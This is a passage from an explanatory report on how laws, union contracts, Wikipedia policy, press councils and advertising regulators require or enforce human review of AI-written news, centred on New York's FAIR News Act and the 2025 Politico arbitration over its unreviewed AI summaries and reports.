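Schleuss is right about the guidelines, but the bill that passed would help with only part of the problem. A newsroom that promises to check every AI text and never does could comply by printing the label. The earlier version would have made the promise enforceable if legislators had added a penalty, but it would also have been harder to defend in court.

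### The governor's decision

The bill needs Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. News coverage up to 4 December 2026 reported neither a signature nor a veto, and she has until 31 December, according to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative. Once the legislature formally delivers a bill, she has ten days to act, not counting Sundays (City & State, 2025). If she signs on 31 December, the label will become compulsory on 1 March 2027.

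Governor Hochul's recent decisions are mixed evidence of whether she will sign the FAIR News Act. In June, Whittaker thought she was likely to sign, partly because she had approved the advertising law. On 20 November, however, she vetoed a bill requiring generative AI platforms to warn users about inaccurate output. She objected that the warning would have covered artistic content too and might have violated free-speech protections, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). That bill had also passed almost unanimously, so the FAIR News Act's large majorities are a poor guide to her decision. The FAIR News Act is narrower, since it covers only news media, but American courts protect news more strongly than any other kind of speech.

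She may also have been watching the courts. On 13 November the technology trade group NetChoice sued to stop New York's mental health warnings on social media. Berg (2026) notes in *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado.

Hochul could also sign the bill in exchange for a chapter amendment, in which lawmakers agree to revise the law the following year. The amendment could define "substantially" or narrow the attorney general's powers. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, counts at least five such deals among the 61 bills she had decided by 23 November. She vetoed 21 of the 61.

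### The Council of Europe's draft

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has considered asking for what New York dropped. In September 2026 its Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, produced a draft resolution on AI and work. According to *Consiliul Europei cere verificare umană pentru conținutul creat cu AI*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, the draft asks that people verify journalism that AI has generated or significantly altered before it is published, and that a person or organisation explicitly take editorial responsibility for it.

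These are the two conditions of the EU exemption, but the draft makes them a standard for all such journalism, with no option to publish unchecked text under a label. Adevărul reports that members adopted the draft, but it becomes a resolution only when the Assembly itself adopts it, so the text is a proposal until there is a record of that vote. An adopted resolution would not bind governments or newspapers, though a press council or national parliament could copy its wording. It avoids most of the constitutional problems because no official would inspect a newsroom to enforce it.

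### Three legal designs

A legislature that wants people to check AI output can mandate checks, require labels on unchecked text, or make publishers liable for harm caused by errors in the text.

| | Order to review | Label unless reviewed | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | New York's bill of July 2025 | Article 50(4) of the AI Act | The Air Canada chatbot case |
| Before publication | A person must review the text | A person reviews the text, or the publisher labels it | No duty |
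| Who acts on a breach | A public authority | A public authority, often after a complaint | The injured person |
| What that side has to show | That nobody reviewed the text | That AI wrote an unlabelled text and the exemption does not apply | An error, usually some fault, and a loss |

The designs also give publishers different reasons to pay for a check. Suppose a proper check takes an editor fifteen minutes and costs $10.

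If an order requires a review that costs $10 and sets a $5,000 penalty for skipping it, skipping saves money on average unless the authority catches more than one skipped review in 500. An authority that does not inspect newsrooms regularly may catch far fewer.

Under a label rule, the publisher pays for the check only if the label would cost more than $10 in lost readers and advertising, so an article that earns $3 will not be checked.

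Under liability, whether a check saves the publisher money depends on who gets hurt. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an error that would injure somebody, the check catches 70% of these errors, and one victim in ten sues and wins $10,000. The check then saves the publisher an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $7 per draft, which is less than it costs. If awards are around $800, as in the Air Canada case, the saving falls to 56 cents. This calculation leaves out damage to the publisher's reputation, and the chance of a lawsuit is much higher than one in ten if the error defames a politician.

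Liability works best where a mistake harms an identifiable person's finances or reputation. No official has to inspect a newsroom beforehand, and a court judges the result instead of the paperwork. But liability doesn't help a reader who goes to a bookshop for the nonexistent *Tidewater Dreams*, because nobody will sue over a wasted trip. A small publisher may also drop a risky but accurate story for fear of a lawsuit.

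A requirement for human review is easier to justify where the state regulates its own work. A government can order its tax office to have an official check every AI-written leaflet without interfering with the press. England already requires human markers for its exams. The order would still need to specify what the official has to check.

For European news, requiring a label on unreviewed text is the best of the three, mainly because publishers choose whether to claim the exemption for reviewed text, and nobody has to ask about their editing unless they claim it. In the United States, requiring the label may be unconstitutional. If the courts rule that it is, legislators will have few ways to regulate news other than liability.

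## Enforcement by contracts, professional bodies and platforms

New York's legislators dropped the duty to review AI-made news, but an American employer can still take on that duty in a union contract. The best-documented test of such a clause was at Politico, a political news company owned by the German publisher Axel Springer. Its journalists used their contract to end two AI products whose output no editor had checked.

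### Politico's two AI products

The PEN Guild, the union for journalists at Politico and its energy publication E&E News, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that materially affects job duties or could lead to layoffs. AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and, in the contract's words, "involve human oversight".

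The first product, Live Summaries, ran during the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. AI wrote running accounts, and Politico posted them near the top of its homepage without human editing and outside its normal publishing system. One summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's stylebook bars, and the AI credited political actions to the wrong people. NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025) alleges that the company then removed the errors quietly instead of following its usual correction procedure.

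The second product was the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which Politico developed with an outside company and launched in March 2025 for subscribers to its expensive Pro service. A subscriber entered a topic and received a policy report of about 500 words that no editor had seen. The report had a headline, Politico's branding and citations to its journalists' articles.

Staff tested Politico's AI tool by asking what two nonexistent groups, the "Basket Weavers Guild" and the "League of Left-Handed Plumbers", were lobbying Congress about. *Politico's AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports that the tool replied that the weavers were worried about a data privacy proposal and that the plumbers supported a bill to make tips tax-deductible. Staff taped printouts of such reports to a newsroom wall.

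Few paying subscribers would ask that trick question. Another error is more serious because it appeared in a report on a real subject. The tool referred to the "potential overturning" of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, although the Court had overturned it in 2022 and Politico had broken the story before the decision came out. Politico's product team corrected this and some other early errors after the newsroom pointed them out.

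### Management's defence

Politico made several arguments that did not fit together well. Workers told Reiber (2025), whose article *AI in Court* appeared in a socialist organisation's labour publication, that the company first described the summaries as "just transcripts". Reporters don't transcribe speeches, so on this view the tool did not affect their jobs and no notice was due. The company said the Report-Builder was still in beta testing and worked more like a search engine for Politico's articles than a replacement for journalists.

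The broadest argument was that the contract's standards did not apply to the tools at all. At the hearing, which began on 11 July 2025, deputy editor-in-chief Joe Schatz testified that the Report-Builder was "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering staff had built it and editorial workers did not review its output. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes Nieman Lab's account of the transcript. Asked whether he would publish some of the faulty reports as articles, Schatz said he would not, because the information and the way the tool had organised it did not reflect reality.

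This defence is close to circular. If AI output is exempt from the duty of oversight because editors don't oversee it, a company can avoid the duty by breaching it. The stronger part of the argument is that a publisher also sells things that are not journalism, such as conference tickets and databases, and nobody expects a reporters' contract to govern all of them. But the Report-Builder drew its value from the reporters' work, cited them by name and carried Politico's brand. A subscriber could hardly know that a report about an article was exempt from the standards the article had to meet.

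The Chicago Sun-Times made a similar division in practice when its circulation department bought the "Heat Index" supplement and its newsroom never read it.

### The ruling of November 2025

In a binding ruling on 26 November 2025, the arbitrator found that Politico had breached the contract with both products. The Communications Workers of America (CWA), the NewsGuild's parent union, counts two breaches: the company did not give 60 days' notice to bargain, and it used new technology to perform tasks without human oversight.

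To find a breach of the oversight clause, he had to decide that it covered both products. His finding on Live Summaries means that capturing a political event as it happens and summarising it for publication is newsgathering, even if software does the work and a reporter would never have made a transcript. The Report-Builder fits less naturally because it only reworked articles that Politico already had. Including it makes the clause considerably broader than the word "newsgathering" suggests. It also means that a company cannot take a tool out of the contract by having another department build it.

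His findings also help define "human oversight". People had chosen and launched the tools and, in the case of the Report-Builder, repaired some faults afterwards, but that was not enough. In its summary of the award, the union stresses that nobody edited the live summaries before they appeared and that the reports had no editorial review, despite "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards. On this reading, oversight has to cover the output as well as the system.

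The award does not settle how much oversight would have been enough. Neither product had any editorial review, so the arbitrator did not need to say whether an editor who monitored the summaries live, or who read one report in ten, would have satisfied the clause. He also limited his comparison of AI with people to the cases before him, writing that where accuracy and accountability are the baseline, AI "as used in these instances" cannot yet match human output. Politico could therefore still introduce a different tool if it gave notice and assigned an editor.

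Politico's chief executive, Goli Sheikholeslami, and its global editor-in-chief, John Harris, told staff that they respected the decision and would honour the contract. They also said that the company must adapt quickly and does not plan on "being left behind". *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints their statement in full.

The two sides then spent nearly six months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 the union announced that the company would close the Report-Builder and would not revive Live Summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

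The clause allows AI with oversight, so closing the Report-Builder goes further than it requires. But reviewing each report would have turned an instant service into a research desk run by Politico. Subscribers would have had to wait for an editor to become free, and the editor would then have needed about two minutes to read a 500-word report and perhaps fifteen to check its claims against the cited articles.

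### What made the clause enforceable

The union could bring the case in its own name, so it did not depend on an individual reporter, who might have feared for her job. The union also did not have to prove that anyone had been harmed, whereas a reader misled by a summary would have needed to show a loss, as Moffatt did against Air Canada.

Notice was the easiest duty to test, because it only required checking whether the company had told the union 60 days before launch. "Human oversight" was vaguer, and it helped the union that Politico did effectively no review. If an editor had glanced at each summary for five seconds, the case would have depended on the meaning of oversight, which the contract does not define in the way the European Commission defines human review.

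The union could get evidence because its members worked there. They could use the tool, print its mistakes and compare them with articles they had written. A senior editor then had to answer questions about the reports at the hearing. An outside regulator would have had to request this evidence and testimony, which a press council can seldom compel.

The process was slow, however. The union dates its first grievances to August 2024. These must have concerned the convention summaries, because the debate came later and the Report-Builder launched the following March. The ruling came fifteen months after the first grievance, and the agreement on the remedy six months after that. Subscribers could buy reports for more than a year before Politico agreed to stop. By then the convention and the election were long over, and readers who had seen the errors in Live Summaries got nothing.

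An arbitration award binds only the two sides, so the ruling is a precedent, as the union calls it, only in a loose sense. Another arbitrator may find the reasoning persuasive but has to apply the wording of a different contract.

### The clause at Ziff Davis

Contract wording can differ a good deal. Ziff Davis, which owns technology and games sites, reached a tentative three-year agreement with its union in July 2024. It requires "human beings with editing responsibilities" to direct the creation of any generative AI content and give it editorial review, according to Nieman Lab, whose reporter read the contract. The agreement does not restrict the AI's tasks, which may include writing headlines or whole articles.

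This clause is better than Politico's in one respect. It specifies the reviewer's job and calls for editorial review of the content, so a company could hardly argue that its engineers had done the overseeing. It also covers any content that generative AI creates, which leaves less room to dispute what counts as newsgathering. But it does not specify what the editor has to check, and an editor could comply on paper by approving a draft she had skimmed.

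A notice duty such as Politico's can improve review indirectly, because the union can use the 60 days to ask who will read the output. But neither contract would clearly have stopped the "Heat Index" supplement. A notice clause applies when an employer introduces a tool, and the Sun-Times had not introduced one. It had bought finished pages from a syndicate that did not know how its freelancer had written them. The Ziff Davis wording comes closest to covering this case, if it extends to content that the company buys.

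Contracts also cover few people. Only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, though another 41% said they would join if they could. Freelancers such as Buscaglia usually fall outside newsroom contracts. Screenwriters and actors are better placed because their unions bargain with most of the major studios at once. The NewsGuild has tried to reach more people with a public campaign, News Not Slop, which demands that journalists "have the final say in published work", but employers are bound by that demand only if a contract includes it.

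### Wikipedia's quick deletion rule

Wikipedia has no employment contracts with its volunteer editors, and a stranger can submit an AI-written article in seconds that may take a volunteer an hour to check. Pages normally stay up while editors discuss deletion for about a week, so a few people with chatbots could produce bad articles faster than the community could remove them.

In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia therefore added a ground for speedy deletion, the procedure that lets an administrator remove a page without a discussion. The ground covers pages that a language model generated and no human reviewed. Administrators cannot watch anyone write, so they look for traces that a reasonable reviewer would have removed. There are three kinds:

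- text meant for the person using the chatbot, such as an offer to expand the article or a remark about the model's last training update;
- references to works that do not exist, with links that never worked or identification numbers that belong to nothing;
- citations that make no sense, such as a paper on beetles in an article about a software company.

An overly smooth style is not enough on its own to trigger the rule. The rule avoids much of the trouble with AI detectors because it does not depend on guessing who wrote the sentences. It does not apply to a person who writes stiffly but cites real books.

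Some of these checks need no judgement. A modern ISBN, the number that identifies a book, has 13 digits. Multiplying them alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results must give a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 the total is 100, so the number is valid. An ISBN made up at random passes this test one time in ten, and three made-up ISBNs all pass one time in a thousand. But a valid ISBN does not prove that a reference is real, because a model may attach one book's ISBN to another book's title.

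A finished text seldom shows whether anyone reviewed it, but a chatbot message left in the second paragraph shows that nobody did, because anyone who read the page would have seen it. Invented references are slightly weaker evidence, because peer reviewers at leading conferences have let many of them through. However, an editor doing the fact-checking the European Commission expects would have looked up at least some of them.

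A writer can get round the rule by deleting the chatbot's remarks and the dead references but leaving the false statements in place. The page then no longer qualifies for speedy deletion, even though the writer hasn't reviewed its substance. The rule also covers only whole pages, so an unreviewed AI paragraph in an existing article stays until another editor notices and removes it. Editors may also wrongly delete a page, since a genuine source can look invented if its website has closed or the writer mistyped a digit. The author can ask for the page back, but a newcomer may not know that.

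In March 2026 the English Wikipedia's editors tightened the general policy to bar the use of language models to generate or rewrite article text. It makes narrow exceptions for light corrections to an editor's own writing and for translations by people able to check them. Previously, an editor could defend an AI-drafted passage by showing that she had checked it against the sources, but even a thorough check is no longer enough. The EU exemption, by contrast, lets a publisher run text written entirely by AI as long as somebody has reviewed it.

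The stricter policy spares volunteers from arguing about how carefully somebody read a draft, but it is much harder to apply because a well-checked AI paragraph may show no sign of AI use. In practice, the quick deletion rule still deals with the clearest cases, and the general ban relies on editors' honesty or on patterns across many of a person's edits.

### Press councils and advertising regulators

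Press councils hear complaints that a publication has broken the profession's code. They mostly judge the published article, not the tools used to produce it. The code that Britain's Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) applies requires publications to "take care" not to publish inaccurate or misleading information, and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly.

A duty of care suits AI text fairly well. If a British paper had published the swimming pool report unread, it could hardly claim to have taken care, and the complaint would probably succeed. If its reporter had compared the draft with the minutes and missed one date, the paper would have a reasonable defence to the charge of carelessness but would still have to correct the date. The swimmer would get her correction either way, whereas a complaint under Article 50(4) might bring her only a label. But IPSO's complaints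 committee would have little to object to in an unreviewed article that happened to be accurate.

A German case shows that a professional code does not always deter misconduct. In April 2023 the magazine *Die Aktuelle* advertised on its cover the first interview with the racing driver Michael Schumacher, who has not appeared in public since a skiing accident in 2013. A chatbot had made up his answers, and the magazine revealed this only inside the issue. Human review would not have prevented this, because the editors already knew the answers were made up.

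The German Press Council's strongest sanction is a public reprimand, which publishers agree to print. It cannot impose fines. *Die Aktuelle* faced heavier consequences from its publisher, Funke, which apologised and dismissed the editor-in-chief within days, and from Schumacher's family, who later obtained €200,000 in compensation. People without fame or a good lawyer would be less likely to get either result. Some publications do not belong to a press council, and websites that post hundreds of AI articles a day have little reason to join one.

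Advertising regulators can be stricter about proof. Article 50(4) leaves out most AI-written advertising, but the British advertising code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish them. Suppose a mattress company's AI writes that nine in ten physiotherapists recommend its product, and nobody checks. If the Advertising Standards Authority receives a complaint, the company has to produce a survey it held before publishing the claim. If it can't, it has broken the code, even if a later survey supports the figure.

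This comes close to a duty to review, since somebody must have checked the claim against the evidence beforehand. It is also easier to enforce, because the authority needs only the survey and doesn't have to find out how long an editor spent on the text. But it covers only claims that evidence could prove. An AI-made picture of a happy sleeper needs no evidence unless it misleads people about the mattress.

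The authority cannot fine anyone either. It tells the advertiser to withdraw or change the advertisement and publishes its ruling. It can also ask media companies to refuse the advertisement, and it can refer persistent offenders to public officials. A company that sells under its own name has some reason to comply, but a trader who opens a new web shop every month may have switched to another shop before the ruling appears.

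### Speed and reach

The differences in speed come mainly from how much each body has to find out before it can act.

| | Union contract | Press council | Advertising regulator | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | The union | Usually a reader or the person reported on | A consumer, a competitor or the regulator | Any editor who spots a trace |
| What decides it | The contract, documents and witnesses | The article and the publisher's reply | The claim and the advertiser's evidence | Traces on the page |
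| Typical time | Months or years | Weeks or months | Weeks or months | Minutes or hours once an administrator sees it |
| Result | A binding award, then a remedy | A correction or a reprimand | Withdrawal of the advertisement | Deletion |
| Who escapes | Employers without such a contract | Publishers outside the council | Traders who ignore rulings | People who remove the traces |

Wikipedia can delete pages quickly partly because an administrator can restore one in a moment. By contrast, an arbitrator who wrongly closed a product could drive away a company's customers. A newspaper could use Wikipedia's method for outside submissions, rejecting any article with an invented source or a leftover chatbot message before an editor spends time on it. It would still have to review the articles that passed.

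The arbitration was the slowest of these procedures, but it was the only one that examined how a publisher had organised its checks and ended with the publisher giving up the tools. This was possible because Politico had accepted the duty when it signed the contract. Few employers will agree to that unless their staff can bargain for it, and the publishers with the weakest checks tend to have the fewest staff to bargain for it.
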